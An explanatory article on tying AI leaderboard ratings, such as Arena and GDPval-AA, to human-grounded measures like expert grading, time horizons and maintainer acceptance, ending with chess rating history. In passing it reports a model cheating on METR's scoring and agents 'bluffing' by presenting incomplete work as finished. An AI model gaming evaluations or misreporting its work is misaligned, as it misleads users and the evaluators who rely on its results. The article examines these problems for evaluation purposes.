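# Keeping model-versus-model evaluation scores anchored to human-grounded performance

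## What a ranking of models against each other can and cannot say

A model-versus-model ranking orders AI systems by the results of contests between them. Two systems get the same task, a person or a program picks the better result, and a statistical model turns many of these verdicts into one rating per system, as chess federations do for players. These rankings spread quickly from 2023 on for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They need no answer key, and they keep separating systems after a fixed exam no longer can, because two models that both pass can still differ in how often people prefer their answers.

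A contest gives only a relative result, though, and people who buy or regulate these systems usually want to know how much of a job a system gets done, how much of a worker's time it saves, and whether an expert would pass its work. A *human-grounded measure* is a result of this kind, based on people's work, their time, expert grading or outcomes in real use. A *model-versus-model score* is a rating computed from comparisons between AI systems, whoever or whatever judges them. Anchoring means tying the score to the measure, so that a number on a leaderboard corresponds to some amount of useful work. Contests alone establish less about that correspondence than readers might assume from the four-digit ratings.

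### Voters, AI judges and ladders

The best-known arena with human voters is Chatbot Arena, which a research group called LMSYS opened in April 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad" before the site reveals the names. The group chose paired votes because thousands of strangers are hard to hold to one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026 Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first at 1,527, seven points above Gemini 4 Argon.

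On other leaderboards, a language model replaces the human voters. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) printed grades from GPT-4 next to the ratings from human votes. WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks, goes further and computes ratings from an AI judge's grades. *WB ELO* explains that this saves money. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and comparing them all at about $15 a pair would cost some $18,000. Grading each model's answers separately costs $5 a model, or $250 in all. WildBench's developers therefore grade separately, derive "virtual" wins and losses from the grades, and compute ratings as if the models had been compared directly.

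Finally, ladders have the competitors act against each other, in a game or a debate. RedTeam Arena is similar, but there a person plays against a model and tries to get it to produce a target phrase. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes how it rates models, phrases and players jointly. A debate or chess ladder for AI systems puts a model on both sides and takes the result from a judge or from the rules of the game. The arithmetic is the same whether a "win" meant a visitor's preference, a higher grade from GPT-4 or a checkmate.

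### From wins to ratings

Most of these rankings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a single strength $\xi_i$ and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Chess uses the same curve in other units, named after Arpad Elo:

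$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The two agree if $R = (400/\ln 10)\,\xi + c$, or roughly $173.7\,\xi + c$, for any constant $c$. In the Elo form, a 400-point gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger side's probability of winning is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%. With a gap of 200 points, it is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or 76%. The two Gemini models at the top of the November 2026 board are seven points apart, which gives the higher-rated one a 51% probability, so voters who expressed a preference between them would split almost evenly.

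Angelopoulos and colleagues call the conversion to chess-like numbers (multiply by 400, add 1000) "purely cosmetic", which is right for predictions. But multiplying by 400 produces chess units only if the fit used powers of ten, as the Arena's older ranking script did. With natural-logarithm strengths, a 100-point gap means the higher-rated model has a 56% chance of winning, rather than 64%. Readers therefore need to know the formula to interpret a published gap.

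There are two ways to get ratings out of results. Elo's own method updates after every game:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - P_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, $P_A$ is the chance the formula gave A before the game, and $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. With $K = 32$, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing. The method suits chess, where players improve and games happen all over the world, because each update needs only the two current ratings and the result. The order of results also affects the rating, so ten wins followed by ten losses against the same opponent leave a player lower than ten losses followed by ten wins.

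Online Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, which is a defect when a language model's weights are frozen. Arena's team said it dropped Elo updating in December 2023 because it had the complete record of games and most of its models did not change over time. (Models behind a company's interface can change without notice, so the team also began to list dated versions separately.) It had found the online ratings unstable, and for a while had averaged them over 1,000 random shufflings of the games. A Bradley–Terry fit avoids the problem by using all the results at once to find the ratings that make them most probable, so game order has no effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that such a fit does not adapt when the mix of votes changes, whereas online ratings do adapt but never settle.

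### How Arena computes its ratings

Arena now calculates its ratings with a logistic regression and several corrections. Each vote is a row of data, with +1 for one model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for every other model. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The site draws some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. This makes the ratings reflect all pairs in the pool equally.

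LMSYS (2024) added style terms to the regression for differences between the two answers in length, headings and lists, so that it can attribute part of a win to formatting rather than to the model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records further changes. In July 2025 the team strengthened its existing filter against repeats of over-represented prompts, which discards around 10% of submitted votes, and improved the weighting for models with few battles. In May 2026 it added corrections for voters' bias towards the left-hand answer and for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. These changes may all be improvements, but they also mean that a model's rating can change when neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it has.

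According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard and usually has many more. Arena shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. More votes narrow those intervals, but the intervals cover only sampling error, so a rating can be precise to within three points and still have no known relation to useful work.

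### The missing origin

Adding 500 to every Arena rating would not change any difference $R_A - R_B$ or any predicted win chance, so no vote could show which set of ratings was right. A measurement scale has an *origin*, the place where its zero lies, and a *unit*, the amount of ability one point stands for. Contests between models cannot determine the origin, so Chiang and colleagues choose it by setting one strength to zero, which they can do "without loss of generality".

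The leaderboard's history shows the effect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) lists GPT-4 at 1225 and the small open model Vicuna-13B at 1054. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) lists the same March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1299 and Vicuna-13B at 1125 as of 16 October 2025. Both scores rose by more than 70 points, which does not mean that either model improved, and the gap between them barely changed, from 171 to 174. The later Vicuna entry may cover a later release under the same name.

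The usual remedy is an *anchor model*, a fixed system whose rating the operator holds at a chosen number. The software fits the ratings, then adds the same constant to all of them so that the anchor lands on that number. Arena is widely reported to hold Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 1114, and it does so in some of its output. For example, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* tracks ratings over time with Mixtral held at 1114.

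The public leaderboard does not match. Mixtral scored 1206 there in October 2025 and 1198 in a February 2026 copy of the board in Cherry AI's *Model Rankings*. A pinned score would not drop by eight points, so Mixtral was presumably not the public board's anchor in that period. The published code does not use a consistent anchor either. An early version of the Arena's script shifted all ratings so that LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, scored 800. The worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the package that now produces the leaderboards, names no anchor and gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124, compared with 1462 on the October board.

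Those last two numbers differ by more than a change of zero point, which would shift every model's score by the same amount. Going from the example to the public board adds 338 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 365 for OpenAI's o3 and 327 for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 is above o3 in the example but below it on the board. The example uses a smaller set of votes from mid-2025 and doesn't correct for style, so the gaps between models differ, and no choice of anchor would reconcile the two lists.

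Even when an anchor holds, it only sets the numerical level of the ratings. On the October board, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 256 points above Mixtral, which gives a predicted win rate of 81%. Pinning Mixtral at 1114 makes Gemini's rating 1370 but does not change the predicted win rate. To infer from 1370 how many support tickets or bug reports Gemini can handle, someone would have to find out how many Mixtral can handle and how that number changes along the scale.

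LMArena says that pinning Mixtral's score makes scores from different periods comparable. I think it only makes them comparable with Mixtral as each period's voters judged it. The same analysis found a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding prompts. If Mixtral does worse on those than on the earlier mix, any model that handles them better will rise relative to Mixtral without having improved.

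Ratings from separate leaderboards also can't be compared directly, because each fit sets its own zero point. A model rated 1450 for both coding and creative writing is not necessarily equally good at both. *Polyrating* (2024) proposes fitting ratings jointly across tasks, partly to make them directly comparable.

### Ratings that depend on who else is in the pool

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength rating, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. The models being ranked are good at some kinds of request and poor at others, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can still beat A. When that happens, the ratings depend on which models are included.

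Take three invented models. A beats B in 60% of contests, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 60%. With only A and B in the pool, A leads by 70 points. Now let C in, with equally many contests for each pair. The fit has to reproduce each model's total of wins. Per round of two contests, A collects 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 wins, B collects 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and C collects 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. B comes out on top, although A still beats B as often as before. If C's developer then enters a second, identical copy (which draws with the original), B's lead more than doubles. With A pinned at 1000:

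| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1000 | 930 | – |
| A, B and C | 1000 | 1047 | 953 |
| A, B and two copies of C | 1000 | 1109 | 982 |

A and B do not change between rows. In the last row, the formula predicts that B beats A in 65% of contests, but B actually wins 40%.

Arena states that its weighting keeps the ratings unbiased however often it samples each pair. The weighting does remove that dependence on sampling, but the ratings still depend on which models are in the pool, because an "even mix of all pairs" changes when a model joins or leaves. If the results fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a newcomer would add noise to the estimated gap between two existing models but would not shift it. The worse the fit, the larger the shift can be. Operators can check the fit by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for each pair.

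Something like this may have happened to GPT-4. In December 2023, Arena rated the March version at 1201 and its June replacement at 1152, 49 points lower. One explanation its team considered was that the March version was no longer on the site and had never been compared with the models added after July. Voters might also have changed, or have preferred the older version. By October 2025, with new votes for the March version and a revised method, LMArena rated the two at 1299 and 1282, a gap of 17. Most of the original difference had disappeared, but the published ratings don't show how much of it came from the pool of models.

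### Order, unit and level

It helps to separate three questions about any such ranking. $R$ is a model's rating, and $H$ is its result on a human-grounded measure, such as the share of customer requests it resolves without a colleague stepping in.

A ranking has the right order if a higher $R$ always goes with a higher $H$. Two stable rankings can still disagree about the order. In Stanford AIMS Lab data from Arena-Hard-Auto, a leaderboard with an AI judge, OpenAI's o1-mini scored slightly above the larger o1-preview (0.79 against 0.78), while human voters in October 2025 put o1-preview 37 points ahead. Neither ranking measures which model does more useful work.

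**Is the unit right?** The unit is right if 100 points correspond to the same known difference in $H$ everywhere on the scale. Contests only fix the unit in terms of the odds of winning, which reflect how consistently one side wins, not by how much. If A's answers save the reader ten seconds more than B's on every task, a judge who always notices gives A every contest, and the fitted gap grows without limit. A judge who notices half the time and otherwise flips a coin gives A 75% of contests, a gap of 191 points, even though the time saved is the same. *Dilation* means that gaps between systems are larger on the model-versus-model scale than on the human-grounded one, and a very consistent judge can easily cause it.

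**Is the level right?** A ranking alone can't show what $H$ corresponds to a given $R$, because one model would still be in first place even if every model on the leaderboard failed at the task. The Arena collects a little evidence about level by letting visitors vote "both are bad". But its early ranking script discarded that information before the fit by scoring the vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie between two excellent answers.

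*Score inflation* is a rise in score without a matching rise on the human-grounded measure. If a model scores 1,400 and its successor scores 1,500, but both resolve 62% of customer requests, the extra 100 points are inflation with respect to that measure. They might be real gains on another measure, such as how pleasant customers found the exchange, so a claim of inflation has to name its measure. The two scores must also be measured from the same zero point. The top text rating was 1,484 in October 2025 and 1,527 in November 2026, but the 43-point difference alone does not show progress or inflation, because nothing in the two lists shows that they share a zero point.

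In an arena with human voters, people supply every verdict, so the scores are grounded in human preference. That may be nearly enough for a product whose purpose is agreeable conversation. Chiang and colleagues also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But a vote records which answer somebody liked better on reading it, generally before they have relied on the advice or used the code. The style terms exist because length and formatting sway those votes. Removing these effects gives a cleaner measure of preference, but it still doesn't measure how well the work was done. Arena now heads its text leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", which fairly describes what the votes can answer. In June 2026 it opened a separate leaderboard for agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. That leaderboard draws on user behaviour,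 such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again.

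## Choosing the human-grounded measure

Anyone who wants to tie a ranking to useful work must first choose $H$, and the choice can greatly change the result. In October 2025, two groups published measures of how well AI does paid professional work. On one, the best model matched or beat a human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. On the other, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a standard a client would accept. The groups had chosen different work and different standards for success.

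The main measures differ in how close they come to real use. Experts can grade AI work against human work, researchers can time people on the tasks a model completes, users can accept or reject the AI's work, and a trial can compare people working with and without AI. Measures closer to real use tend to be slower, and they cover fewer models and kinds of work.

### Experts grading AI work against human work

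The 47.6% comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks built from the work of professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations. One task is to produce a touring band's stage plan as a one-page PDF. Contributors needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

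The published results cover a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Other experts in the same occupation see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied the human's. Each model made three attempts at every task and three graders judged each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. At just over an hour each, these comparisons take about 2,000 hours of expert time, which would cost $120,000 at an assumed $60 an hour.

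Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before relying on such a figure, a reader should check whether experts or OpenAI's automated grader produced it.

GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's finished work, so its score has a human reference point that an arena rating lacks. The score counts ties as wins, which puts parity above 50% when some comparisons tie. If model and expert are equally good and a fifth of comparisons end in ties, the model wins 40%, ties 20% and scores 60%. Arenas that count a tie as half a win would give it 50%.

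GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work hard. The prompt supplies the full context, the model cannot ask questions, and the tasks avoid proprietary software, personal data and dealings with colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the context, performance fell. Presentation also affects the score. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its formatting and correctness, together with better tooling, raised its win rate by five points. A win rate also treats every loss alike, so a slightly clumsy spreadsheet counts against a model as much as one that would have cost the client money.

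The 2.5% comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video and audio. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630, although half had taken under 12 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept them. Manus scored highest of the six agents, but its 2.5% is now over a year old and is a poor guide to current agents.

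Freelance design work, with its large files in unusual formats, was much harder for the agents of 2025 than documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index omits jobs that need back-and-forth with a client, but it is useful for anchoring because it rates agents on an Elo-type scale that includes the human deliverables, fixed at 1,000. An agent's rating therefore shows whether evaluators preferred its work to a freelancer's.

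### What GDPval-AA keeps and loses

Two thousand expert hours per model is too much for a leaderboard that adds several models a week. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, therefore runs a cheaper version called GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts the same 220 tasks once. One of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' submissions without seeing the models' names. The company fits ratings to the verdicts, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error were around 26 points, so the three were effectively level.

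The substitution keeps the realistic tasks, the reference files and the blind pairwise comparison, and makes it practical to test far more models under the same conditions, whoever made them. It may also preserve much of the models' ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts in 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other in 71%. That is encouraging, but their grader was a different judge, and a 66% agreement rate could hide a consistent bias towards particular models.

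GDPval-AA drops human professionals as both graders and opponents. Every comparison is between two models, so even with DeepSeek's model fixed at 1600, no point on the scale corresponds to a human's work.

The unit is uncertain as well. With version 2.1, Artificial Analysis switched to Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges' mistakes. In its standard form, if a judge picks the truly better submission with probability $\eta$, then

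$$P(\text{judge prefers } A) = \eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the chance that A's submission really is better. Suppose A wins 80% of verdicts. An ordinary fit gives A a lead of 241 points. If the judge is right 90% of the time, $p$ must be 87.5%, and the lead becomes 338. The submissions and verdicts are the same in both cases. Artificial Analysis reports that the change shifted scores but largely preserved the order.

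GDPval-AA also seems to spread models further apart than comparison with human work does. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at about 1,494 on version 2 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962. Under the Elo formula, that 531-point gap implies a 96% win rate. On GDPval, the two models' rates against experts were 84.9% and 67.3%. If ties count as wins, those rates give odds of 5.6 and 2.1, and the ratio between them corresponds to a gap of about 175 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests ran the models with different tools and handled ties differently. Still, the gap on GDPval-AA is about three times as large, and an operator should check for this kind of stretching before treating a large gap on an AI-judged leaderboard as a large gap in useful work.

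The same OpenAI announcement, from July 2026, reports a GDPval-AA rating of 1,748 for the company's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but has no GDPval win rate in its results table. OpenAI's researchers had created GDPval nine months earlier to compare models with industry professionals, and the GDPval-AA rating doesn't include that comparison. Win rates near 85% leave little room to separate better models, so Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. The resulting scores can still rank models, but they are no longer anchored to human performance unless someone keeps running the human comparison as well.

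Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval-AA from its composite score, the Intelligence Index. AA-Briefcase, which AI judges also grade, now carries most of the weight in the index's knowledge-work category.

### How long the work takes a person

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in units of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human time of tasks that it completes half the time. The fitted curve looks familiar:

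$$P(\text{model completes task}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the Bradley–Terry curve with a task in place of the opposing model. Because people's times fix the tasks' strengths, the horizon is measured in minutes rather than arbitrary points.

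Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Because o3 fails half of the tasks at that length, it can't be trusted with two-hour jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon two doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about a quarter as long. That is roughly 28 minutes for o3, and the 99% horizon would be much shorter.

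Tasks that take people ten times as long are not always harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who converts arena ratings into hours with one straight line would misjudge models in the 2-to-30-minute range.

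How long a task takes also depends on who does it. According to *BRIDGE* (2026), the people METR timed knew the field but had no context for the specific task, like a new contractor. Kwa and colleagues also timed work on issues from METR's own code and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A one-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take ten minutes for the person who would normally do it.

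Although people set the units, software determines whether the model succeeded. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating attempts. If a model exploits the scoring, a horizon in human hours can overstate how much human work it does.

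### Whether people accept the work

Acceptance tests deal with that problem by asking the people affected by the result whether they would accept it. In software, these are the maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project. For the 2026 study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR researchers had four active maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that uses automated tests to score fixes for real software issues. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

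The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without being told which ones they were, and accepted only 68% of them. Without that control, ordinary disagreement between reviewers would have been counted against the AI. After adjusting for it, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score. The agents could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, so some rejected changes would probably have been accepted after a short exchange. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and four people from three projects are a small sample of software development.

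An AI judge makes a cheaper version possible here too. The software company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 with maintainers, who helped define what makes a change acceptable. In Artificial Analysis's version, tests and GPT-6 Luna grade attempts at 132 tasks, and an attempt that fails any blocking requirement scores zero. Unlike GDPval-AA, FrontierCode keeps an absolute standard, because a change has to meet the requirements however badly other models do. Evaluators still have to check with maintainers whether its scores match real merge decisions.

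Outside software, the nearest equivalent at scale is Agent Arena. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session in which a visitor gives an agent a task, and records what happens. Random assignment matters because users who chose their own model might give the strongest ones their hardest work. In one week Arena logged 160,480 tasks, 17.5% of them writing code and 10.8% research.

The index, as Arena now describes it, combines four signals. Task Completion is how often users confirm that a task is done, and Praise vs Complaint compares their positive and negative remarks. Steerability is how well the model handles corrections, and Bash Reliability is how often it avoids causing command-line errors. Arena has already redefined the last two. The index does not include downloads, although visitors downloaded files more than 50,000 times that week and a download suggests that somebody wanted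 the file.

These signals are cheap and quick to collect, and they are closer to real use than a vote between two chat answers. I would not treat them as a final anchor, though, because users can only report problems they notice during the session. Arena's team found agents that presented incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believes such an agent may well press the approve button. Bash Reliability isn't a human judgement, though it may help explain human judgements.

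The index has the missing-origin problem as well, since Arena reports each model's *net improvement* over the average model:

$$\text{net improvement of } m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar{Y}_j$$

Here $\bar{Y}_m$ is the mean outcome in sessions with model $m$, and $M$ is the number of models. If users confirm that one model completed 75% of its tasks and the average across models is 70%, that model scores +5 points. If better models then raise the average to 80%, it scores −5 with the same completion rate. The operator therefore needs the completion rate itself for anchoring.

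### People working with and without AI

None of these measures shows whether AI makes people more productive. A model may produce acceptable work that takes longer to request and check than to do by hand. To measure productivity, researchers have to let people use AI on some of their work but not the rest, and compare the two.

In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR measured how AI affected the time developers took to complete tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and paid the developers $150 an hour. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards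 they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. That gap is a good reason not to anchor a leaderboard to users' own estimates of time saved.

The result applied to those tools and to people who knew their code extremely well. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among developers who had returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Neither estimate rules out no effect.

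METR's researchers thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Randomisation can't correct for the tasks developers held back, because those tasks never entered the trial.

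Final output is a further step beyond time per task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Measuring coding activity would therefore make AI look up to six times as useful as measuring releases would. Part of the difference may come from review, testing and deciding what to build, which faster coding does not remove. Releases are close to what a software company sells, but they arrive late and reflect so many other influences that evaluators can rarely use them to tell one model from the next.

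### What makes a human baseline sound

Every measure so far depends on which people take part and the conditions they work under, and a carelessly measured human baseline can change a result more than a new model does.

The first decision is whom to recruit. METR's contractors and staff differed by a factor of at least five on the same issues, so "human level" means little without specifying which humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median tested person on a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. That baseline is reasonable for puzzles nobody has seen before but would be poor for tax advice. For a decision about replacing or assisting particular workers, the baseline should come from people who do that job and have the usual background knowledge.

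Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. A flat fee encourages people to stop as soon as the work looks adequate, while an hourly rate gives them no reason to hurry. A bonus for quality or speed can help if it is based on the same criteria as the model's score. Reporting the rate and terms is more useful to readers than describing the experts as "well compensated", as Patwardhan and colleagues do.

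Time limits can distort a baseline without anyone noticing. If five of ten people finish a task in two hours and the other five give up after eight, averaging only the successful attempts gives two hours, although the typical person would need much longer or never finish. METR's estimates use successful attempts, so they are open to this distortion, especially on the hardest tasks. Operators should publish the number of failures next to the average time.

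The people and the model also need comparable tools. If the model can search the web and run code, a person who can do neither is a weak opponent. If the people are told not to use AI, their compliance needs checking, because people paid for remote work may use it anyway. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. Screen recordings, supervised sessions, or asking people afterwards without threatening their pay would each catch some of this.

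The number of different tasks and people in the sample matters more than the number of verdicts. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model cover only 220 tasks. At a win-or-tie rate of 85%, 220 tasks can leave a margin of error of up to about five points either way, however many graders judge each task. GPT-5.5's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.4 is smaller than that, though testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Each occupation has only five tasks, which is far too few to decide whether to use a model for, say, bookkeeping.

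Some tasks are beyond any available person, and for those a human comparison can at best check the result.

### When the people start using AI

A human baseline also becomes outdated as people change how they work. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes unaided, 40 minutes with last year's model and 30 with this year's. The new model cuts the time by 50% compared with unaided work, but by only 25% compared with how the analyst works now, with last year's model. If an operator switches from the first comparison to the second without saying so, the measured benefit halves even though the model is just as useful.

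The same happens with quality. GDPval's experts supplied their deliverables in 2025. If OpenAI collected new ones from professionals who now draft everything with AI, they would be harder for models to beat, and win rates would drop. Keeping the old deliverables avoids the drop but compares models with a way of working that is disappearing. METR's follow-up shows that the unaided comparison may also become impossible to update, as fewer people agree to work without AI.

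The unaided baseline is still better for tracking progress because it stays fixed. Operators should therefore preserve as much of it as they can now, including the deliverables, the times, the dates, and a record of which tools people used. A buyer deciding whether to pay for a new model needs a comparison against staff using their current tools, repeated whenever those tools change. The two results belong in separate columns with separate names.

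For most leaderboards, I would use expert comparison or acceptance as the regular anchor and run an occasional trial to check whether gains on that anchor save people time. The costs and delays below are rough estimates for a new operator. I left out GDPval-AA because it has no human measure.

| Measure | Cost | Delay | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour in agent sessions | Low per task, once a service has many users | Days | Which models to test further; whether an update has made users less satisfied |
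| Time horizon | Thousands of human hours to build the task set, then little per model | Days to weeks per model | How fast ability is growing; which lengths of task to try delegating |
| Expert comparison with human work | Up to about 2,000 expert hours per model at GDPval's scale | Weeks | Whether a model's finished documents are good enough to use with review |
| Acceptance by clients or maintainers | Minutes to hours of a qualified reviewer's time per item | Weeks | Whether to let a model submit work of that type, and how much review to plan for |
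| Trial with and without AI | Hundreds to thousands of paid working hours | Months | Whether to buy a tool for a given group of staff |
| Releases, sales or other final output | Low if records exist, but hard to attribute to AI | Months to years | Whether AI has raised what an organisation delivers |

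## Evidence from chess and Go, where machines also played people

Once operators have a human-grounded measure, they need to check whether scores from contests between machines track it. Chess has the longest record of this. Programs have played each other for ratings since the 1980s, and they have also played rated people under the same rules. The two kinds of rating can therefore be compared directly, and they diverged repeatedly between 1985 and 2000.

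### Seven cuts to one rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, known by its Swedish initials SSDF, began rating chess programs in 1984. Its members played the games at home on their own computers, at tournament speed and usually in matches of 20. By the end of 1994 they had played more than 40,000 games. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists 162,991 games, played by 435 computers.

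SSDF knew that games between programs yield only relative ratings. It had therefore arranged several hundred tournament games between computers and people and used the results to set the level of its list, as it explained in a Q&A from about 1995. It expected any program that played enough Swedes to end up near its listed rating. It specified Swedes because it thought US ratings ran about 150 points higher for the same strength. It also admitted that games against people were getting harder to arrange as the programs improved.

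The level did not hold. Chessprogramming Wiki's *SSDF* lists the corrections, each of which lowered the whole list:

| Year | Points taken off |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, then another 23 |
| 1986 | 17–22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

The seven corrections total roughly 280 points, enough to turn an even match into an 83% score, and all went in the same direction. If SSDF had only set the zero point wrong, one good correction should have been enough, apart from some noise.

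By December 1999 the program Chess Tiger was rated 2696. Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, asked whether that could be right, since only 11 people had a higher rating from FIDE, the international chess federation. There was little evidence from games against people to settle the question. Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analysed 168 games between people and 30 combinations of program and hardware. The programs scored 64.3% against opponents with an average rating of 2419, which is the score expected of a single program rated 2542 (95% interval 2504 to 2579). But each combination had played only one to eleven games, so the data gave a fair estimate of the programs' average level but almost no information about how much they differed in strength.

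### Tomic's argument about the unit

In May 2000, when other enthusiasts were calling for the SSDF list's ratings to be cut by about 200 points, Ratko Tomic argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that a cut was the wrong repair. He thought the list rated top programs too high and bottom programs too low compared with people. If so, the main problem was dilation, an error in the scale's unit rather than its origin.

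Tomic's explanation was that programs were too similar. They all relied on short-range tactics, tuned opening books and endgame tables, and they were all weak at strategy. People differ in more ways. Better tactics therefore help a program a lot against another program that is otherwise alike, but less against a person who can steer the game away from tactics.

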